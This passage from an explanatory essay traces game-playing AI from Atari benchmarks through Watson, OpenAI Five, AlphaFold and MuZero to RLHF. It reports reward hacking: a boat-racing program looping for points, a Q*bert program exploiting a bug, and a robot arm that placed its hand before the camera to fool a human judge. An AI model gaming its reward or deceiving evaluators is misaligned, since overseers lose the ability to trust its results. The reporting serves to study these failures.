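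Researchers tried to get around this by changing where the program starts or what it is rewarded for. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started training from moments saved during human play, some of which were much closer to the next reward. Their program did substantially better than earlier ones in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but it depended on people having found the way first. Others added an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, which encouraged exploration before the program had scored any points.

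### From 42 years of play to two hours

DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) built on that idea. Its program estimated the value of game points and novelty separately. It had a range of settings for how much to explore and how far ahead to look, and during training it came to favour the settings that earned the most points. It was the first program to beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the set that had become standard. It averaged 999,998 in Seaquest, where DQN had scored 1,705 in 2013.

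Agent57 took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play on a real console, to pass the human baseline in every game. The hardest was Skiing, which adds the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run. Agent57 scored −4,203 there, against −4,337 for the human, giving it a normalised score of 101%. MuZero, which learned a model of each game, had earned much higher scores than earlier programs in many games, but it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

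Agent57 needed so much experience partly because of its design. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced a revised version, MEME, which passed the human baseline in all 57 games after 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. In the game Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion. But Agent57 reached 253,000 after 90 billion frames, compared with MEME's 84,000 after one billion, so longer training still helped.

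In 2019, other researchers introduced the Atari 100k test, which set a much tighter limit of 100,000 decisions per game. At four frames each, that is a little under two hours of play, about as long as Mnih and colleagues' human player had practised. EfficientZero, a 2021 program based on MuZero, reached a median normalised score above 100% under this limit. In 2023 a program called BBF (for "bigger, better, faster") scored slightly above human level on an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. BBF used a larger network than DQN and learned from each stored experience many times, without searching ahead, so it used extra computation to make up for limited practice.

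These results show that programs don't always need millions of simulated games to learn from an exact score. But the test is easier than the full set of games. Its designers picked its 26 games partly because existing methods could already learn them, and Montezuma's Revenge is not one of them.

### Memorising the game

Unlike a human opponent, the Atari emulator starts almost every game from the same state and always responds to the same actions in the same way. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed how much a program could gain from this without learning to play. They tested the Brute, an algorithm that doesn't need to interpret the screen. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and replays the best one so far, with an occasional random change that might improve it.

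Their remedy, called sticky actions, makes the emulator ignore the program's choice a quarter of the time and repeat the previous action. This soon throws a memorised sequence off course, but a program that responds to the screen can recover. They compared the Brute and DQN after 50 million frames of training:

| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
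| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

An earlier study had found the Brute ahead of the best learning method in 45 of 55 games. Under different test conditions, it beat DQN in two of the five original games, but its scores collapsed in all five when sticky actions were added. DQN's scores barely changed, which is good evidence that it had not simply memorised sequences. DeepMind had already tried to prevent memorising by waiting a random number of frames before each test game, but Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well under that rule because the game remains perfectly predictable once it has begun.

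### How good was the human?

On the human-normalised scale, 100% is the score of a player with about two hours of practice at each game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the world records on the same scale. The median record was 4,400%, or 44 times as far above random play as that player's score. Rainbow, a successor to DQN that many papers had called superhuman, had a median of about 200%.

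Agent57 beat the baseline in all 57 games, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputed that this amounted to superhuman play and proposed using world records instead. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) reported that its own program matched or beat the world record in 22 of the 57 games.

World records are an awkward standard too. They come from enthusiasts who may have played one game for years, and a record attempt can last for hours, whereas Bellemare and colleagues stopped their test games after five minutes. Bellemare and colleagues had warned in 2012 that human scores were hard to use fairly, because people often don't play for points and already know what ladders, keys and balls are. The weak baseline undermines the claim that by 2020 programs had overtaken the best people at Atari, as they had at chess and Go, but it doesn't affect comparisons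 between programs, since they all use the same one.

### Points without progress

An exact score can still reward the wrong behaviour. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis a program could do best by never serving, because it then lost no points. Machado and colleagues note that in some games a program can collect small rewards in an endless loop while ignoring what a person would regard as the goal.

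The best-known case comes from *CoastRunners*, a non-Atari boat-racing game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described it in December 2016. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. OpenAI's program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

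Programs also find bugs. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg reported that their program completed the first level of Q*bert and then hopped around, apparently at random. The platforms began to flash, the next level never started, and the program gained close to a million points.

In each case the score counted the points correctly, but it was a mistake to treat points as a measure of playing well. A bug in Q*bert does little harm when the aim is only to compare learning methods, though it can distort an average. A designer who cares about the race could reward only finishing it, but the program would then face the same difficulty as in Montezuma's Revenge, with no reward until it happened to reach the end. Another answer is to learn the reward from people's judgements of the program's behaviour, an approach researchers first tested partly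 on Atari in 2017.

### Playing through a camera

Sticky actions made the emulator less predictable, but the game still paused until the program chose an action. John Carmack, who programmed the video game *Doom* and later founded the AI company Keen Technologies, criticised this in a talk at a conference in Edmonton. According to *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), a summary by the talk's host, Amii, he tried to avoid such "turn-based" simulations by building a robot that plays Atari with a camera and a joystick.

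The delay mattered more than the poorer picture. According to the slides for Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, image networks coped with a wide range of distortions, and temporal-difference learning tolerated the delay. But the programs that did best on the emulator performed poorly once the company added latency. The slides give no scores, but they specifically mention methods, including BBF, that learn to predict what will happen after the action just taken. This makes sense, because with a delay, the next image shows the effect of an earlier action. Delaying the training games by the same amount would help only if the delay never changed, so according to the slides, a more robust solution is needed.

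Reading the score was the hardest part. An emulator can read it from the game's memory, but a camera has to recognise digits that look different from game to game. The robot gets an exact reward only because the company eventually built its own display unit, which runs the emulator and shows each reward as a coded square beside the picture.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished system, which costs less than $1,000. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after the screen changes, not counting the time a network needs to choose an action. That delay is similar to a person's reaction time, but the game advances about ten frames during it. The robot also practices at the game's normal speed. It spent five and a half hours learning each of six games, and repeated runs gave consistent results. The experiments took about 145 hours in total, and nobody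 had to intervene.

Javed and colleagues then moved the trained programs to a second robot built to the same design, and all six did worse. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two of the games, they let the program keep learning on the new robot, and its play improved. They did not test emulator-trained programs on the robot, but they expect a simulation and a real machine to differ more than two machines of the same design do.

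## 2011 to 2022: taking game-playing methods into practical tasks

Between 2011 and 2022, three companies that had built game-playing programs tried to apply their methods to practical tasks. IBM went from a quiz show to cancer treatment, OpenAI from video games to web pages and a robot hand, and DeepMind from Go to proteins and video compression. Most such tasks have no rules that determine a score, so each team needed a substitute.

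### IBM's Watson

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful *Jeopardy!* players ever. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. For each clue, Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers and used more than a hundred scoring methods to assess the evidence for each answer. A statistical model then combined the scores to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. IBM trained the model on old *Jeopardy!* clues, for which the show had supplied the answers.

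Watson's betting drew on IBM's work on board games, but little else in the system did. Gerald Tesauro, who had built TD-Gammon, helped to write a simulator of Jeopardy! with statistical models of human contestants. His team used temporal-difference learning on simulated games to train a neural network that estimated Watson's chance of winning from the state of the game. Watson used this estimate to help decide how much to bet.

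Cancer treatment has no answer key like the one for old quiz clues. The best measure of a treatment is how long and how well patients live, but that takes years to observe, and nobody can find out how the same patient would have done on a different drug. In 2012 IBM began working with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose doctors supplied their own judgements in place of an answer key. The resulting product, Watson for Oncology, took in a patient's details and sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid.

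In July 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the medical news outlet STAT reported that the doctors had trained the system on a small number of invented patients. Internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test case, the system suggested giving a man who was already bleeding a drug that can cause severe bleeding.

Hospitals judged the product mainly by how often it agreed with their own doctors. At a hospital in Bangalore, it agreed with the doctors' original decisions in 73% of 638 breast cancer cases. When the doctors later reviewed the disputed cases, taking newer treatments into account, agreement rose to 93%, although the program's advice had not changed. A South Korean study of colon cancer put agreement at just under half. Agreement rates don't measure whether patients did better, and they can't be used to show that a program is better than the doctors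 it is compared with.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project, which it put on hold in 2016 before doctors had used it to treat patients. University of Texas auditors found problems with the contracts and spending but gave no opinion on whether the technology worked. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data and analysis products to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. Press reports put the price at more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health companies.

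The lack of a score was probably only one cause of Watson's problems in cancer treatment. Watson also had to interpret doctors' notes, and IBM promised a great deal before it had evidence from patients. But IBM had improved Watson's quiz performance by testing each change on thousands of old clues and keeping the changes that helped, and it had no equivalent test for cancer treatment.

### Web pages as games

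OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a platform that let a learning program use other software as a person does, by viewing the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that a program trained on many games and websites would learn to handle unfamiliar ones quickly.

The release included 1,000 Flash games, small games that ran in web browsers, but only 100 had a reward. Each game stored its score in a different way, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score from the screen. The games also kept running while the program chose its next action. Programs could still learn simple games. One learned Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21. People scored no better than −11 because the game ran at four times its normal speed.

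Web pages were harder to turn into games. OpenAI's first set, Mini World of Bits, had 80 small tasks, from clicking a particular button to replying to someone in a simulated email program. For more realistic tasks, such as booking a flight, the program used recorded copies of websites so that it would not book real flights. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) contrasted these tasks with simulated games and named a well-defined reward as one of the main challenges. The recordings also let the program start again after a mistake, but they could replay only responses that somebody had captured.

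Checking whether a program has filled in a form correctly is fairly easy, but getting the program to do it even once is hard. If a booking takes ten steps and the program picks at random from 20 possible actions at each, it will succeed about once in ten trillion attempts. Until its first success, every attempt earns a reward of zero, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) noted in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* that a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence, so learning stagnates.

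The programs that did better learned from human demonstrations. OpenAI's program solved some of the browser tasks by imitating them, and Shi and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning to complete a range of web tasks. Liu and colleagues used demonstrations to narrow down the kinds of action the program should try at each step. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web tasks, later told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that such programs needed a language model first, and the AI researcher Shunyu Yao has given a similar explanation. OpenAI eventually abandoned Universe in favour of Retro, a library of old console games that run on emulators.

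### OpenAI Five

OpenAI chose the game Dota 2 because it has some of the difficulties of practical tasks. Two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. For each decision, it chose from at least 8,000 actions.

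OpenAI Five learned by self-play, without tree search. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five players on a team. The system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. The final result of a game was little help in judging any one of its thousands of decisions, so the researchers added smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources, and used their own knowledge of the game to set the size of each reward. Berner and colleagues report that these rewards were important to the system's success.

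Training took 180 days over ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or roughly 7 × 10^22 FLOP. OpenAI estimated that the program played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota. It had played about 10,000 years' worth when it lost to professionals at The International, the game's main tournament, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0.

The match used a restricted version of the game. Players normally choose from 117 characters, called heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17. That allows 19,448 sets of ten heroes, compared with about 90 trillion for the full list. OpenAI also removed items that let one player control several units, and wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. When OpenAI tried training with up to 25 heroes, the program reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones, but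 not professional level in time for the match.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 99.0% when the 3,140 games its opponents abandoned are excluded. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it at least once. Public play was a tougher test than one match against champions, but KataGo's later defeats suggest that opponents with unlimited practice against a fixed copy could have found more weaknesses.

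OpenAI acknowledged that methods like this can need more experience than is practical to collect outside a game or simulation. Berner and colleagues expected their approach to extend to other contests between two teams if a computer could run hundreds of thousands of simulations at once, a condition that few practical tasks meet.

### The robot hand

The most direct transfer from OpenAI Five was its training software, Rapid. OpenAI also used Rapid to train a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, as Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues describe in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). An existing program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to learn to turn them without dropping the cube.

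The hand's controller learned entirely in simulation, where the reward was exact. It earned points for moving the cube closer to the desired position and another 5 for reaching it, and it lost 20 for dropping the cube. But the simulator was far from perfect, because real fingers slip and bend in ways that are hard to calculate, and the faces of a cube catch on each other.

OpenAI addressed this with domain randomisation, which trains a system in many different versions of a simulator. Tobin, Fong and colleagues wrote in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that, if the versions vary enough, the real world may look like "just another variation". Without randomisation, the network that located the cube from camera images misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation but by 129° in reality. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

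In earlier work, the team had chosen the amount of variation by hand. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice:

- start with a single simulation, based on measurements of the real hand;
- set one property, such as friction or the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range, and test the controller there;
- widen the range if the controller does well, and narrow it if the controller does badly;
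- repeat this for the other properties as training continues.

By the end, the simulated cubes weighed between 36 and 158 grams, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its real strength. No single way of moving the fingers works well in all these conditions. The network had a form of memory and learned to adjust to each simulation as it went along. In tests, it flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after some practice than on its first attempt.

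The controller practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The team then tested several versions on the real hand, with ten trials each. They started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is about as difficult as solving it and easier to set up. The full sequence had 26 turns and 17 flips of the cube, and a trial counted as half complete after 22 of these 43 steps.

| How OpenAI varied the simulator | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Half | Full |
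|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, about two weeks of training | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatically, several months, widest ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatically, several months, widest ranges | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

The best version completed the full sequence in two of ten trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. The sequence was unusually long, since almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 turns. The comparison between versions suggests that randomisation helped, but the improvement in the later rows came partly from more training, because the two-week versions also used a quarter of the usual computing power.

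Transfer from simulation to the real hand was also fragile. An earlier controller for turning a plain block had averaged 18.8 successes in a row on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again after changing the hardware and the simulation. In 2021 Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, said the company had closed its robotics team and gave the shortage of data as a reason.

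### AlphaFold and a blind contest

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids fairly easily, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years, its organisers collect proteins whose shapes researchers have just measured but not yet published, so entrants can't adjust their programs to fit the answers.

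CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The organisers lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so 70, 85, 95 and 100 would give 87.5. It is objective and quick to calculate, though not exact, because the measured shapes contain small errors. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, regards a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

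DeepMind's first AlphaFold led the contest in 2018. AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 in 2020, far ahead of the other entrants. DeepMind later released predictions for about 200 million proteins. John Jumper, who led the work, and Demis Hassabis shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction.

CASP tested AlphaFold 2 independently, but the network was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that researchers had measured over several decades and put in a public database. DeepMind adjusted the network's weights to reduce the distance between its predictions and these measurements. Unlike a game's reward, a measured structure shows where each atom should have been, so AlphaFold 2 didn't have to discover good answers by trial and error.

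### How much of AlphaGo was in AlphaFold 2?

Ten years after the match against Lee Sedol, Hassabis presented AlphaFold as the first scientific result of AlphaGo's success. He argued that AlphaGo had shown that AI could handle an enormous number of possibilities, and that DeepMind then turned to protein folding. He added that the company had since applied AlphaGo's "groundbreaking approach" to many other areas of science. The two designs have less in common than this suggests:

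| Component | AlphaGo | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | Yes | Yes, of a different type |
| Learning from examples that people had collected | Yes: human games | Yes: measured structures |
| Learning from the program's own output | Yes: self-play games | Yes: its more confident predictions |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Self-play | Yes | No |
| Tree search | Yes | No |

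The third row comes closest to a shared technique. DeepMind had a trained network predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins with no measured structure, and added the more confident predictions to the training data. This resembles self-play, but the predictions had no independent check, whereas self-play has the result of the game.

AlphaFold 2 took more from research on language. Its network used attention, a way of relating distant parts of a sequence, which had become popular through machine translation. It also learned to fill in hidden parts of related protein sequences, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words. The first AlphaFold used a residual network, a design from image recognition that AlphaGo Zero had also used.

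Hassabis has a better case if he means that people and confidence carried over from AlphaGo to AlphaFold. He and David Silver, who led AlphaGo, both co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper, and AlphaGo's victory in Seoul may well have made DeepMind more willing to attempt a 50-year-old scientific problem. That is a real influence, but it isn't a transfer of game-playing methods. Hassabis has much stronger technical support when he calls AlphaProof, a later program that proves theorems, the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture.

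### MuZero and video compression

DeepMind had more success transferring an actual game-playing method when it applied MuZero to video compression. A video encoder chooses a number from 0 to 255 for each frame, and a lower number gives a better picture but uses more data. The whole video must stay within a target size, so if the encoder uses too much data on a quiet opening, it has little left for fast action later. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, used MuZero to choose these numbers frame by frame for an encoder that YouTube uses.

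The team could calculate the file's size exactly, along with a measure of picture quality based on the differences between the original pixels and the compressed ones. But some videos are much harder to compress than others, so the same quality may be excellent for one and poor for another. Mandhane and colleagues therefore had MuZero compete against its own past results on the same video at the same target size:

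- if the new attempt and the past average both meet the target, the reward is 1 for better quality and −1 for worse;
- otherwise, the reward is 1 for exceeding the target by less than before, and −1 for exceeding it by more.

Suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second, and MuZero's past attempts averaged 500 with a quality of 38.0. A new attempt at 510 with a quality of 38.2 scores 1, while an attempt at 530 scores −1 whatever its quality, because it exceeds the target. Comparing each attempt with past ones made compression much like a two-player game in which MuZero's opponent was its own record, which improved as MuZero did.

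MuZero trained on 20,000 short video clips. During training it searched ahead before each choice, as it does in Go. Searching would be too slow for everyday encoding, so the finished system used the network's first choice without search. On 3,062 new clips, the better of two versions needed 6.28% less data than the encoder's standard method to reach the same pixel-based quality. It exceeded the target size in 16% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard method.

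Viewers don't judge a video by comparing pixels, however, and the saving was only 1.88% on VMAF, a measure designed to predict their ratings. The reward was accurate, but it measured only part of what YouTube wanted. *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (DeepMind, 2022) reports an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. Google DeepMind (2023) extended the work to how the encoder groups frames and refers from one to another.

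When DeepMind presented MuZero, David Silver told the BBC, in *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, that in the real world "no-one gives us a rulebook". Video compression, though, is closer to a game than most practical tasks are. The encoder is a program, so MuZero trained on the real encoder, could restart immediately and did no harm when it failed. Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2022) that the compression work was "one tiny step into the real world".

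### Did success follow a reliable score?

| Task | Reliable score | Free practice at the real task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | No | No | IBM sold most of the business |
| Web tasks | Yes, but nearly always zero at first | Partly: recorded websites | Little progress without human examples |
| Dota 2 | Yes | Yes, with restrictions | Beat the world champions |
| Rubik's cube hand | Yes | No: imperfect simulator | Two full successes in ten |
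| Protein structure | Yes | Not needed: known answers | Close to experimental accuracy |
| Video compression | Yes, for pixels | Yes | About 4% less data |

Cancer treatment, the only task here without a reliable score, was the clearest failure. But a reliable score wasn't enough for the web tasks or the robot hand to succeed. A program could check a completed form, and OpenAI could count the turns of a cube, yet neither project produced a dependable system. The web agents struggled to find any successes to learn from, and the hand was held back by differences between simulated and real fingers.

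AlphaFold 2 fits the idea that a reliable score helps, but it does not show game-playing methods spreading to other fields. It learned from a large collection of known answers and did not use the methods most closely associated with games. Reinforcement learning did best in Dota 2 and video compression, where the program could practise freely on the task itself and received useful rewards early in training. That pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from the same few cases it is meant to explain.

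Risi and Preuss (2020), in *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond*, thought that moving a complete game-playing system to a different kind of task was possible but extremely difficult, and expected researchers to recombine parts of such systems instead. MuZero's compression system fits this description, since it needed a new kind of reward and did not use search after training. But these six projects are all famous, and companies rarely publish attempts that fail early. A fairer test would include the projects that DeepMind and OpenAI tried and abandoned without announcing it.

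## 2017 to 2023: language models overtake games

While OpenAI and DeepMind were trying their game-playing methods on practical tasks, the largest training runs moved from games to text. As of 2017, the two largest reported runs were for Go programs, but by 2023 nearly all of the largest were for language models.

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), by Rahman, Owen and You of the research institute Epoch AI, lists 81 models that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The list starts with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained with over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. The next two are language models from 2020, Google's chatbot Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3. Of the 81 models, 69 are language models and 63 date from 2022 or 2023. The list includes no game-playing program after AlphaGo Zero.

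| Model | Year | Trained on | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | 2 to 3 × 10^23 |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | Dota 2 | 7 × 10^22 |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | StarCraft II | about 6 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Text | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Text and images | about 2 × 10^25 |

The figure for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is a rough estimate. DeepMind trained 12 networks for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs, which are assumed to have run at a third of their top speed.

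The list stops in early 2024 and leaves out models whose developers published too little for an estimate, so there may be other game programs above 10^23 FLOP. But that level is no longer close to the largest training runs. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and Epoch AI now estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

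### When did a language model pass AlphaGo Zero?

Published estimates disagree about when language models overtook game-playing systems in training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which puts the change in 2020. In other estimates, no language model passed AlphaGo Zero until August 2021, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced that October, took about four times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

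Rough estimates can't establish whether GPT-3 or AlphaGo Zero took more computation to train. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, for a total of 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 operations. AlphaGo Zero's larger network played 29 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move and about 3.4 × 10^10 operations per simulation. If games averaged 150 moves, the total is 2.4 × 10^23. If they averaged 200, it is 3.2 × 10^23, slightly more than GPT-3's. Epoch AI regards even its most reliable estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three, so these totals are too close to rank.

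By this count, DeepMind used nearly all of the compute to play the games and very little to adjust the network afterwards. OpenAI didn't have to produce most of GPT-3's training text, because people had already written it.

Games led in compute only briefly, and their lead depended on very few runs. *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the largest models of the early deep learning years classified images, and that games took over around the mid-2010s. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that AlphaGo Zero had used 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Carey (2018) explained in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that this implied the largest run was doubling in size every three and a half months. On Lyzhov's figures, the record for compute then grew by only half in three years.

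Sevilla and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo began a separate series of very large training runs, which big companies could afford but most researchers could not. They are not confident that these runs are distinct from other training runs. If they are right, the games lead of 2017 partly reflects how much DeepMind was willing to spend on Go, and is weak evidence that AI developers in general found games the best use of their computers.

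### Predicting the next word

A language model such as GPT-3 learns by predicting the next token in a text. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows.

After the words "I boiled the kettle and made a cup of", a network might give "tea" a probability of 0.60, "coffee" 0.25 and "soup" 0.01. The error is then 0.51 if the next word is "tea", 1.39 if it is "coffee" and 4.61 if it is "soup". Training adjusts the weights to make the word that appeared slightly more likely in similar places. An average error of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about seven equally likely tokens.

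A language model's prediction of the next token can be scored as automatically as a chess game, and the scores come much more often. GPT-3 got one for each of its 300 billion training tokens, while AlphaGo Zero had 29 million game results, although its search also gave it a target at every move. The text always contains the right answer, so an untrained network can learn from its first sentence, whereas DQN had to reach a reward by chance in Montezuma's Revenge before it could learn from one.

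The score is exact only for predicting that particular text. In the example, the network gets a larger error for a sentence about making coffee than for one about making tea, although the coffee sentence is no worse. Most people want a program that answers questions or summarises a report rather than one that predicts documents, and nobody scored those abilities during pretraining.

Language models' skills improved because many of them help with prediction. A text might say, "The train left at 14:20 and took 50 minutes, so it arrived at". A network that can add times will predict the next few tokens better than one that can't. Karpathy told Patel that pretraining gives a network knowledge and, separately, develops general procedures. These include in-context learning, the ability to continue a pattern from examples in the text it has just been given. If a prompt lists three English words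 with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model can supply the fourth translation without any change to its weights. Karpathy suspects that the knowledge is partly a hindrance, because models rely on it too much and do badly on anything unlike the internet. He would like researchers to remove some of it and keep the procedures.

### Did checkable tasks lose their lead?

Game-playing programs lost their lead in compute but kept their lead in capability. They were already better than the best people at chess and Go, while no chat model of 2023 was better than the best people at conversation or legal drafting.

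It is harder to say what happened to checkable tasks as a whole, because that depends on what we count as a language model's task. If the task is predicting text, the largest training runs moved from one exactly scored task to another. If it is holding a conversation, AI made very fast progress on a task with no exact score, which Wei's law would not lead us to expect.

The amount of recorded material explains why language advanced faster than housework better than ease of checking does. People had written trillions of words and put them online, but had recorded far less of what their hands do. Neither Wei's five properties nor Karpathy's three conditions include a large supply of human examples. A defender of the law could answer that conversation became trainable only because prediction gave it a score that was easy to compute. But a program can score any imitation against a recording of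 the original, so by that standard laying a table is also easy to check if someone has filmed it. If almost everything is easy to check, ease of checking doesn't explain why language advanced faster.

Language models are evidence against the claim that AI can become good at a task only if that task is easy to check. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that training at their scale needs an automatic score that is easy to compute, even if it measures performance on a different task.

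### From game scores to human preferences

A model that only predicts text is awkward to use. It may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers needed a way to score helpfulness to turn such models into assistants, and they took one from research on games and simulated robots.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their program never saw the real score. It learned by repeating four steps:

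- the program acts in the simulator, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long;
- the person picks the better clip;
- a second network, called the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer;
- the program learns by reinforcement learning to earn more from the reward model.

If the reward model gives clips A and B total scores of R(A) and R(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability:

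e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 0.73. If the person picks B, the error is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. This is the same kind of error as in next-word prediction, with a person's choice in place of the next token.

The simulators still recorded the true score, which the program couldn't see, so the team could check whether this worked. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked almost as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, training on people's choices worked better than training on the real score, because people rewarded the car for getting closer to overtaking before it had earned any points. In Q*bert the program never got past the first level, perhaps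 because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which no score existed, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

A learned judge can be wrong in ways that the rules of a game can't. In one of the team's tests, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera. The robot only appeared to be holding the object, but the person watching approved.

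OpenAI soon tried the method on text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, and the model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article. Copied sentences are seldom false, and even a hurried judge can see that. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues got much better summaries in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), but they had to limit how hard they trained against the reward model. Past a certain point, the summaries' scores kept rising while people liked them less.

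In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to general requests with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was no exact score for the reward model to learn. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in much the same way.

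After language models overtook games in compute, they still used some methods developed on games. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that OpenAI had developed on simulated robots and Atari games and had also used for OpenAI Five. But reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took only 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

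### A misstep, a missing ingredient or a temporary detour

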